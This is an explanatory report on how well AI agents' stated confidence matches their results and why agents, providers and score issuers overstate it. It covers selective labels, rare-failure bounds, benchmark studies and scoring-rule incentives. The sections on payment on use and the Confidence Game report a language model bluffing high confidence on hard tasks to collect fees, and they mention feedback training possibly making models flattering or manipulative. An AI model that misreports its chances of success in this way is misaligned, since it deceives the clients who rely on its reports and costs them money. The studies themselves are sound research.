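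Groups can also depend on time. Dawid considers a forecaster who sees r successes in n trials and forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), the beta mean under a uniform prior. In the long run, these forecasts pass the basic calibration test whenever the success frequency settles down, even if the outcomes aren't independent and the beta model is wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time after a success but only 40% of the time after a failure, perhaps because outages in one of its tools last for several tasks. It succeeds at 80% of tasks overall, and its beta score settles at 0.8, which passes the basic test. Dawid's stricter test uses only trials that follow a success, and on those the score is ten points too low. After a failure the score is 40 points too high, so a client who has just seen the agent fail should wait before giving it more work.

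### Tasks that nobody delegates

A client sees an agent's result only if she hires it. If every client hires only when the score is at least 0.8, no task scored 0.6 produces an outcome. Understated scores that prevent hiring therefore go uncorrected, although clients discover overstated scores when the agents they hire fail.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions, where defendants can fail to return to court only if a judge releases them. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), the problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias. It arises there because doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, who differ from the rest.

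D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that was exploring machine learning for microlending, the business of making very small loans. When a model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

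The same gap appears when an issuer uses old outcomes to test a new score. Suppose clients delegated 600 of 1,000 tasks under the old score and 540 succeeded. The new score would recommend those 600 tasks and 100 of the refused ones. The success rate on the 700 recommended tasks could be anywhere from 77% (540 of 700), if all of the extra 100 would have failed, to 91% (640 of 700), if all would have succeeded, so the issuer can't tell from the record whether the average is above the engineer's threshold. D'Amour explains that the width of this range depends on the share of tasks that the old system refused and the new one would accept.

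Even among tasks with the same score, the ones clients delegate may differ from the ones they keep. A client may know that one part of her code is a mess and do those repairs herself. Suppose that tasks scored 0.8 succeed 80% of the time, but clients recognize the harder half, which succeed 70% of the time, and delegate only the easier half, which succeed 90% of the time. The issuer sees 90% and may raise the score to 0.9. A new client who can't tell the halves apart will delegate both, and only 80% of her tasks will succeed. The issuer could adjust for this if it had recorded what the clients knew, but it usually hasn't.

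The direct remedy is to delegate some tasks at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states the underlying requirement, known as the overlap condition, that almost every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. If clients delegate a random tenth of the tasks they would otherwise refuse, the tester can count each of those outcomes ten times when pooling the results. The draw has to be binding, because letting clients veto the tasks that look worst would make the sample selective again.

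A client with threshold t who delegates an extra task with success probability p loses r(t − p) on average, where r is the value of the finished work. With r = 30, t = 0.8 and p = 0.6, the engineer loses an average of 6 per task. Delegating a random tenth of the 400 tasks she refused would lose her about 240, compared with the 1,800 she gains from delegating the other 600 at a 90% success rate. But 40 outcomes measure a success rate near 60% only to within about 15 points. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 370 outcomes and lose her about 2,200, more than her whole gain. If the score is badly wrong and the refused tasks succeed 90% of the time, she gains an average of 3 from each trial and learns that these tasks are worth delegating.

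The results help every later client, so it makes sense for the issuer to share the cost. A cheaper method for software is for the engineer to do the repair herself while the agent attempts it on a copy of the code. This costs the fee of 4, and someone has to check the result. Purchases and emails are harder to test this way, because the other party's reaction is often part of the outcome. Few clients would agree to random delegation where a failure could be disastrous, so scores for the most dangerous tasks are likely to remain the least tested.

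### Failures too rare to measure

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without deleting anything it shouldn't. If it did so in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A failure rate of 1% is therefore only just on the edge of what the record rules out at the 95% level. In general, the upper bound q after n clean runs solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately

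q = 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations with no deaths or complications. A beta distribution with a uniform prior gives almost the same bound.

For severe harm, 1% is a high rate. If a violation cost the engineer 42,000, such as by losing a customer database, one violation in 10,000 tasks would cancel out what she gains by hiring agent B. She would need 30,000 runs without a violation to lower the upper bound to that rate. One violation in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. These bounds assume that the runs are independent, that they resemble her own tasks and that someone would have noticed a violation.

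Calibration measures barely reflect such risks. If an issuer puts the chance of a violation at zero and the true rate is 1%, its calibration error for violations is only 0.01, and its Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than that of an issuer who states the correct rate. Both measures weight errors by how often they occur and ignore how much damage they do.

Testers can observe more violations by choosing tasks that tempt an agent to commit them, as Qu and colleagues did with the folder that held the only copy of some credentials. Such tests can show which of two agents is more careful. But to turn the result into a probability for ordinary work, an issuer would also need to know how often clients' tasks contain a similar temptation.

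## How well the confidence of AI agents matches their results

Most tests of AI agents' confidence use self-reports, because a researcher needs only a benchmark and one extra question to collect them. Testing an issuer's score would require outcomes from paying clients. In the evidence so far, agents' stated chances of success are often two or three times their actual success rates, and their confidence only weakly predicts which tasks they will fail. The size of the error depends heavily on the model, the kind of task and the quality of the answer key.

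### Before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines of code across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and for each agent, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the attempt, it saw the run so far at three points. After the attempt, it reviewed the finished patch, either with a neutral prompt or with an instruction to look for bugs first.

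| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate, neutral review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate, bug-hunting review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, neutral review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-hunting review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
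| Brier score before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score, neutral review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, bug-hunting review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

In the paper's best-known result, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate in its neutral reviews but achieved 22%. Its forecasts before the work were even further off. If the engineer with the login fault had believed a forecast of 99% and handed over tasks like these, she would have gained an average of 2.6 per task (0.22 × 30 − 4), compared with 20 for doing them herself.

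The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

A forecaster who always stated the model's success rate, whatever the task, would have had a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. All nine Brier scores in the table are worse. The comparison slightly favors this forecaster, because nobody knew the success rates in advance, but a guess ten percentage points off would have added only 0.01 to the score. So an issuer with a rough record of each model's results on similar tasks would have beaten the agents' own estimates by giving all of a model's tasks the same probability.

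The estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the neutral reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. None of the three differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three differences are in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in four.

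Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch makes the reviewer focus on how plausible it looks instead of how hard the task is. One task required an agent to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the setting's exact internal name would be hard to know without a reference. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

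Estimates made during the work fell as the run went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and in Claude's case slightly more, so a drop was not good evidence that the agent had discovered its own mistakes. A client who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded. Between the halfway and three-quarter points, Claude's average must have passed through its true success rate of 27%, so a tester who happened to ask at that moment would have found the average almost exactly right.

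### Asking the agent to look for bugs

The bug-hunting prompt lowered the mean estimate by 12 to 15 percentage points and gave the lowest calibration error for all three models. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

When most tasks fail, anything that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, even if the reviewer has found no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the bug-hunting prompt lowered the reviewer's estimates without making it better at finding faults. The drops were 5 and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and 8 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5. These two models may have found real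 faults, although with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant. In one case, a neutral reviewer gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another function would still leave out the new field.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple recalibration worked much better than the prompt. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past confidences and outcomes, reduced the calibration error of the neutral reviews to 0.01. The researchers probably fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks, because on 100 fresh tasks chance alone would typically move the success rate by about five points. The curve also doesn't change the order of the estimates, so their AUROC stays at 0.58. With an AUROC that low, the corrected estimates would all lie fairly close to 35%.

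Asking several models did not help much either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction (success if their estimate was above 50%, failure if it was below) for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these figures depend on SWE-bench Pro's tests, which determine whether a patch counts as a success. In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. As with τ-bench's faulty answer keys, broken tasks that reject correct patches make agents look more overconfident than they are.

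Suppose 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken, every attempt at them counted as a failure, and the agents were as confident on them as on the rest. The success rate on the sound tasks would then be the measured rate divided by 0.7.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success rate on sound tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
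| Mean estimate, neutral review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Measured overconfidence | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence on sound tasks | 23 points | 46 points | 22 points |

On these assumptions, bad tests account for between a sixth and two fifths of the measured overconfidence, and all three models are still clearly overconfident. The gaps for the two models other than Gemini 3 Pro would nearly vanish only if the agents had correctly solved every broken task, which is hard to believe when they solved at most half of the others. The ranking would also stay weak, with the AUROC of GPT-5.2-Codex's early estimates rising only from 0.62 to about 0.66.

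More generally, suppose that tasks with a certain score truly succeed at a rate q, and that the tests reject a fraction a of good results and accept a fraction b of bad ones. The tester then observes a success rate of

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

If a perfectly calibrated agent gives its patches an 80% chance of being correct and the tests reject a tenth of the correct ones, the observed success rate is 72% and the agent appears overconfident by eight points. Lenient tests can hide real overconfidence. For example, an agent that gives its patches a 90% chance of being correct when only 80% are will look perfectly calibrated if the tests accept half of the bad ones.

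### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Overconfidence is common but varies. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench customer-service tasks with sound answer keys. After finishing, the agents rated their own work from 0 to 100. Three of the paper's twelve metrics, calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score, are based on these ratings. The other nine measure consistency between repeated runs (four), robustness to faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions (three), and safety (two).

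| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Better in recent models; Claude Opus 4.5 does well, while Claude Opus 4.7 is underconfident | All models severely overconfident; newer Claude models somewhat less so |
| Telling successes from failures | Modest for most models; strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | No better than chance for most models; modest for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 |

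Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated on GAIA, but in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment it overestimated its success on software repairs by 34 points. Bad tests may account for a third of that gap, and researchers asked for confidence differently in the two experiments. Even so, a provider that advertises its agent as well calibrated should say on which tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA, so a standard correction, such as subtracting 30 points from every agent's stated confidence, would make its estimates there less accurate.

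Calibration has improved more than discrimination. On GAIA, newer models estimate their overall success rate better but are no better at predicting which questions they will get wrong, and some recent ones are worse at it. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved, but for most models, the runs with the highest confidence succeeded no more often than a random selection of runs.

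Rabanser and colleagues use one minus the Brier score as the confidence part of their overall reliability score. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a value equal to its success rate, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.9 without ever warning a client of a failure. The value can therefore rise from one generation of models to the next just because the models fail less often.

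The overall score leaves out safety because rare violations would barely lower it, even if they were severe. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the most severe count as 1. An agent that commits one of the most severe violations in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, those violations would lower the total by only 0.0025.

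### A good ranking with bad probabilities

An agent's confidence can rank tasks usefully and still be badly wrong as a probability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) asked agents for their confidence at every step, using five models, three prompts and 100 tasks for each combination of method and benchmark. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 completed 32% of purchases on a simulated shopping site. Its confidence at the last step was usually higher for successful purchases than for failed ones (AUROC 0.86), but the calibration error was 0.48.

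A client with time to check only ten of a hundred purchases could sensibly start with the ten that have the lowest confidence values. But she would need to recalibrate the values against past outcomes before using them to decide whether an agent was above her threshold. For GPT-5.1, the calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.66 across all prompts and benchmarks, always because the agent was too confident.

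Agents' confidence is also sometimes poor at ranking successes above failures. With the same prompt on simulated versions of real websites, GPT-5.1's AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Recalibrating such values would give the client little more than the average success rate.

Matsnev also found that a good AUROC can have nothing to do with confidence. On a set of simulated household tasks, multiplying the confidences from all the steps gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers still gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, and each extra multiplication by a number below 1 makes the product smaller. (The paper defines the combined value as a geometric mean, which would largely remove the effect of length, but the errors it reports for the random numbers fit a plain product.) Anyone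 who claims that an agent's confidence predicts failure should therefore first check whether the number of steps predicts it just as well.

A single confidence score can be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague. Matsnev's own prompt has the agent give a second number for how much the client has left unspecified, and ask for clarification when that number reaches 0.5. In a version of the household tasks with details missing from about half of the requests, GPT-5.1 detected 48% of the vague requests with this prompt, compared with 26% with the simplest one, and 94% of its questions were justified, compared with 64%. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate was 27.0% with the longer prompt and 28.6% with the simplest. The extra instructions may have caused the difference, but with roughly 2,500 tasks per prompt, a gap of that size could be chance.

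### A calibrator that reads the whole run

A tester can also look for signs of trouble in how the agent worked and ignore what it says about itself. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text. A low probability means that the model could easily have written something else. The method starts by recording the logarithms of these probabilities for every token in every step of a run.

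It then summarizes the record in 48 numbers. Some describe how the probabilities change from one step to the next, and others how unsteady they are within a step. A third group covers the first and last steps, and a fourth covers the run's overall shape, such as the number of steps. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability of success,

C = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of 48 numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The weights and the constant come from past runs with known outcomes. A penalty on large weights keeps the model from fitting noise, and in the sparse version it sets many of them to zero, typically leaving 15 to 25 in use. Zhang and colleagues chose such a simple model because they had at most 500 runs per benchmark. On factual questions, it had lower average errors than larger neural networks trained on the same 100 to 400 runs, and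 its results varied much less.

They compared it with the agents' stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step, corrected by temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method with one adjustable number. The table gives results for the sparse version on simple factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

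| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Calibration error, last step with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Calibration error, whole-run calibrator | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, last step with temperature scaling | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
| AUROC, whole-run calibrator | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

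The drop in calibration error on HLE, from 0.656 to 0.031, is the most striking result but the weakest evidence that the 48 numbers are useful. The AUROC hardly improved, so the calibrator mostly learned that the agent nearly always fails. Its Brier score of 0.090 is about what a constant forecast of 10% would get if 10% of the answers were right. Temperature scaling in its usual form can pull a probability towards 0.5 but not past it, which puts it at a disadvantage when most tasks fail. Platt scaling has a constant like b and would have been a fairer comparison, but none of the ten baselines uses it, and none just predicts the average success rate. The gains in AUROC on the other two benchmarks are better evidence that the record of the run contains useful information.

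The calibrator transfers well between similar tasks. After training on SimpleQA, it had a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, whose factual questions require several documents, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. It did worse on GPQA, where its error was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one trained on GPQA. A calibrator trained on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro ranked answers on HLE as well as one trained on HLE, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its calibration error was 0.504 because its probabilities reflected the much higher success rate on MMLU-Pro.

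Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which was not in its training data. Its calibration error was 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA's own 165 tasks. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. This is weak evidence that the calibrator is the "universal reliability layer" the paper calls it.

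Most of the method's training labels come from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged whether each final answer was right. It agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked. A calibrator trained on these labels learns to predict the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If 5% of an agent's answers are right, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept 9.5% of all answers. A perfectly trained calibrator's average confidence will then also be 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate.

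An issuer would also need the token probabilities, which most commercial interfaces don't provide, according to Matsnev. And because the method needs a finished run, it can help a client decide whether to accept the work or have someone check it, but not whether to hire the agent.

### Scores for agents already in use

None of these four studies compares an issuer's published score for a deployed agent with the results clients later got. Zhang and colleagues come closest, since their calibrator is separate from the agent, but they tested it on benchmark questions with known answers. A client's tasks are less clearly defined, and the provider may change the model before the outcomes are known.

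The transfer results suggest that if a score learned from benchmarks were applied to clients' tasks, its probabilities would go wrong before its ranking. Because the success rate in real work is different, the probabilities might be far off even if the score still ranked the tasks reasonably well. An issuer could then correct the overall level of the probabilities with a few hundred checked outcomes, which a busy marketplace could collect. More outcomes of the same kind would not fix a poor ranking, which would require new information about the tasks.

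The newest model in the four studies, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, so the studies don't cover agents released since then. Calibration has changed enough between generations that the gaps between confidence and results in older models are a poor guide to those in new ones.

The studies also don't show how people respond to the stated probabilities. The estimated loss of 17.4 per task from trusting Gemini 3 Pro assumes that the engineer takes its 99% at face value. A real client might stop believing it after two failures, or might keep delegating because the agent sounds sure. Researchers could test this by showing clients the same agent's record with different stated probabilities and counting how often they delegate at each level. A field trial could measure both the accuracy of the scores and people's response to them if an issuer published its scores before the work began, recorded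 who delegated, and checked every outcome after a fixed period.

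## Why agents, providers and score issuers overstate

The agents in the tests above had nothing to gain from sounding sure. In a marketplace, a provider usually earns a fee each time a client delegates a task, even if the task fails, so it can earn more by overstating an agent's chances of success.

### Payment on use

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of one kind of repair, and the engineer delegates only when the stated probability is above her threshold of 0.8. If the provider states 0.6, it earns nothing. If it states 0.85, it earns its fee of 4, and the engineer gets an average of 14 instead of the 20 she would have had by doing the repair herself.

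The provider also has no reason to stop at 0.85. Other clients have higher thresholds, such as 0.98 for a repair worth 300, so a claim of 0.99 wins at least as many jobs as any lower one. If every provider reasons this way, all claims end up near the top of the scale, and clients can't tell a provider whose agent really succeeds 99% of the time from the others.

An agent can overstate its chances of success without anyone planning to deceive. Arghal and colleagues point to evidence that training language models on human feedback can make them flattering or manipulative. If the people giving the feedback prefer confident answers, an agent may learn to exaggerate even though its provider never asked for that.

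### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues model the problem as a two-round game between a client and an agent. In each round the client has a task that is either easy or hard for the agent. For their experiments, they assume that the agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and that an able agent finds 80% of tasks easy while a less able one finds 20% easy.

The agent knows whether the task is easy and reports high or low confidence. The client then either pays the fee and delegates, or does the task herself. She sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates. A finished task is worth 1 to her, the fee is 0.1 and her own effort costs 0.5, so her threshold for delegating is a 0.6 chance of success. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them more in fees over the two rounds. The client can't tell the two kinds apart,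 but she knows how common each is.

Universal honesty is not an equilibrium, because if everyone expected it, a strategic agent would gain by lying. A client who believed every report would delegate whenever an agent reported high confidence and would attribute any failure to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task could therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

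A client who expects bluffing may still delegate. Suppose half of all agents are honest, half are able, and every strategic agent always reports high confidence. Two thirds of high reports then come from easy tasks, and 62% of tasks with a high report succeed, just above her threshold for delegating. If only 30% of agents are honest, that success rate drops to 56%. In the final round she ignores all reports and does the work herself, so honest agents lose their fees too.

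### When fear for reputation limits bluffing

In the first round, a bluff can cost the agent its second fee. The risk depends on how sure the client already is that the agent is honest. If she thinks that strategic agents always report high confidence and is 50% sure that this one is honest, a failure after a high report lowers that probability to 13%, and she won't hire it again. If she starts out 90% sure, the same failure lowers it only to 57%, and she will still delegate after its next high report.

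An agent with this second, more robust reputation bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future fees. With the fragile reputation, a bluff earns the current fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if the current fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next one.

If the agent values the future more than that, it bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop completely, because clients would then blame failures on bad luck again and the agent could bluff without penalty. For the nine fragile combinations of beliefs in the experiments, the predicted bluffing rate ranges from 14% to 93%. Making the agent even more patient changes how often the client forgives a failure, but not these rates.

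An agent may also understate its confidence, since a client who doesn't delegate to it never sees it fail. In this model, that can happen only if the client believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

The two-round limit matters most for robust reputations. In the example with 90% trust, a second failure in a row would lower the client's belief in the agent's honesty to 19%, and she would stop hiring it, but the game ends before this can affect the agent's choice. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent all later business, but a robust reputation would probably restrain an agent more in a longer game than it does here.

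The client is also idealised. She knows how common each type of agent is, updates her beliefs perfectly after every result and never hires an agent just to learn about it. Real clients would overestimate some agents and underestimate others, and some would test an agent on a few cheap tasks first.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model would bluff by giving the agent's role in the first round to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. The researchers varied the client's beliefs and the weight of the current fee, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

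The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, despite having information that it would probably fail them, and on 98% of the easy ones. But the prompt described the model as a strategic agent and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore shows that this model often bluffs when bluffing pays and the prompt allows it, but doesn't measure how often a model would bluff in ordinary use.

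Depending on the prompt's wording, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks across the five versions for which the paper reports rates. The headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing. A provider can also choose its agent's prompt, which its clients normally won't see.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task, it did so 72% of the time. Its payoff estimates suggest that it undervalued bluffing. When the client was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average, and it also underestimated how well a robust reputation survives a failure. A model that predicted its clients' behavior more accurately might bluff more, but the experiments tested only this one model.

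In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chance of success. It answered each question twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once as an agent in the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
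| Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was at least 0.9 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled from 0.096 to 0.192, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence. The whole increase therefore should not be attributed to strategic exaggeration. Arghal and colleagues could not identify why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the prompt, raised the limit on answer length, or removed the instruction to reason about the client.

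The loss of discrimination is clearer evidence of harm. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 1.0, and recalibration can't separate tasks with the same report.

### What bluffing costs the client

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a client would lose because of the bluffing in the first experiment. If she believed every report, she would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to honest agents. The largest loss for any single prompt was 85%.

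A client who knew exactly how often strategic agents bluff, and who interpreted their numbers correctly, would avoid only 29% of the loss. She would still lose the other 71%, or about 48% of the potential gains, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

The damage is smaller when more of the agents are able. If every agent is strategic, a client who believes the reports is better off using agents only if at least 64% of them are able. If none are able, she loses more than five times what honest reports would have gained her. Even if all are able, she loses 36% of the potential gains. These figures are calculated from the model's answers, because no client, human or simulated, took part in the experiment.

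### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

An obvious remedy is to fine agents for inaccurate forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a reward or penalty under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what it believes. The squared error behind the Brier score is one example. If an agent reports s and succeeds with probability p, a squared-error penalty with weight w costs it an average of

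w[p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²] = w(s − p)² + wp(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when s = p, so an agent whose only goal is to minimize the penalty will report truthfully.

But the agent, or its provider, also wants the fee c. Suppose the client delegates whenever the report reaches her threshold t, and someone observes the outcome even when she doesn't delegate. An agent with p below t can raise its report to t at an average cost of w(t − p)². It will be honest only if this cost is at least c, which requires

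w ≥ c/(t − p)².

The table shows what this means for the engineer, whose threshold is 0.8, when the fee is 4.

| True success rate | Smallest weight that keeps the agent honest | Engineer's average loss if it lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25c = 100 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 100c = 400 | 3 |
| 0.78 | 2,500c = 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.79 | 10,000c = 40,000 | 0.3 |

The required weight grows without limit as p approaches t, so no fixed penalty of this kind makes every agent honest. The last column shows that the lies hardest to deter cause the client the smallest loss per job, but these losses can still add up if many agents are just below the threshold.

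Large penalties also create problems for good agents. With w = 100, an honest agent that succeeds 90% of the time pays an average penalty of 9, more than twice its fee. If nobody checks the outcomes of tasks that clients keep, the agent does better by understating its chance of success so that it isn't hired. A fixed payment of 5 per forecast would cover the honest agent's loss, but an agent that always fails could then report a 0% chance of success, pay no penalty and collect the 5.

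### Removing the agent's stake, or raising the bar

The problem of self-interested forecasts is older than AI agents. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who uses a weather forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, a proper scoring rule alone may not stop her from exaggerating the chance of rain.

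Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision so that truthful reporting again maximizes her total payoff. The mayor must know how much the forecaster stands to gain to set this payment. An issuer would need to know what a job is worth to a provider, including any future work and publicity. If the issuer can only estimate this, Boutilier shows how to limit the size of the misreporting, mainly by making the penalty rise steeply near the point where the decision changes.

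If an agent's only stake is its fee, such a rule would take back the 4 whenever the engineer hires it. This would remove the agent's incentive to lie, but also its provider's incentive to win work, so a provider couldn't run a business on this scheme alone.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, leave the incentive to exaggerate in place and change the client's response. In their model, an agent receives both a score for accuracy and a benefit from approval. They prove that a client who wants to approve exactly the right agents must use a rule that makes some agents misreport. She can still choose correctly if she sets a bar higher than her real threshold. For squared error, the right bar is

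t + √(c/w).

With t = 0.8, c = 4 and w = 400, the bar is 0.9. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time raises its report to 0.9, because it loses an average of 1 by doing so and gains 4. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time would lose an average of 4.84 for the same gain, so it reports the truth and the engineer rejects it. She chooses the same agents she would have chosen if all reports had been honest.

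But clients can no longer use the reports as probabilities. Every agent with a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 reports 0.9, so another client with a threshold of 0.85 can't separate those above it from those below. The penalty weight must also be at least 100 in this example, since a smaller one would put the bar above 1. And if a provider values a job at 9 because it expects repeat work, the correct bar is 0.95. A client who kept the bar at 0.9 would hire agents with success rates as low as 0.75.

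### When miscalibration itself is costly

The penalties so far apply to single forecasts. A platform that makes thousands of forecasts can instead damage its reputation when outsiders compare its claims with the results. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a platform that recommends products to a customer who can't see its algorithm. The platform wants her to buy, but it faces a penalty, representing reputational damage, that grows with the gap between its claims and the results.

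Guo and Shmaya give a real example from the property website Redfin, which labelled a house a "hot home" if it forecast at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They followed 2,150 such homes in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the data cover one county for two weeks and don't show why the forecasts were too high.

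How the penalty grows with the exaggeration matters as much as its size. A penalty proportional to the gap between the claimed and true rates is large enough to deter small exaggerations. In the engineer's example, deterring an agent with a true rate of 0.79 would take a penalty weight of 100 fees instead of 10,000. But nobody can apply this penalty to a single task, because the true rate only becomes visible over many outcomes.

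A smoother penalty, such as squared error, is close to zero for a slight exaggeration. Guo and Shmaya work through an example using another smooth measure of distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence. A quarter of products are good, and the customer buys if she thinks the chance of a good one is at least 50%. When the penalty has a weight of 1, the platform claims an 82% chance for a group of products of which half are good. Raising the weight to 10 lowers the claim to 55%.

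In this equilibrium, the customer knows that a claim of 82% means 50%, and she would refuse a product with a claim of only 50%, so the platform has to exaggerate to be believed. A customer who understands this loses nothing, but a newcomer who takes the 82% literally and compares it with a threshold of 80% would make a bad purchase.

Guo and Shmaya also show that, for a broad class of distance measures, the platform's best possible profit never falls as the cost of miscalibration rises. It can increase, because customers believe the platform more. In one of their examples, a platform facing a low cost can persuade customers to follow at most half of its recommendations. An issuer may therefore gain by making its scores easy to check, if clients notice and reward it.

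### Platforms that profit from lenient scores

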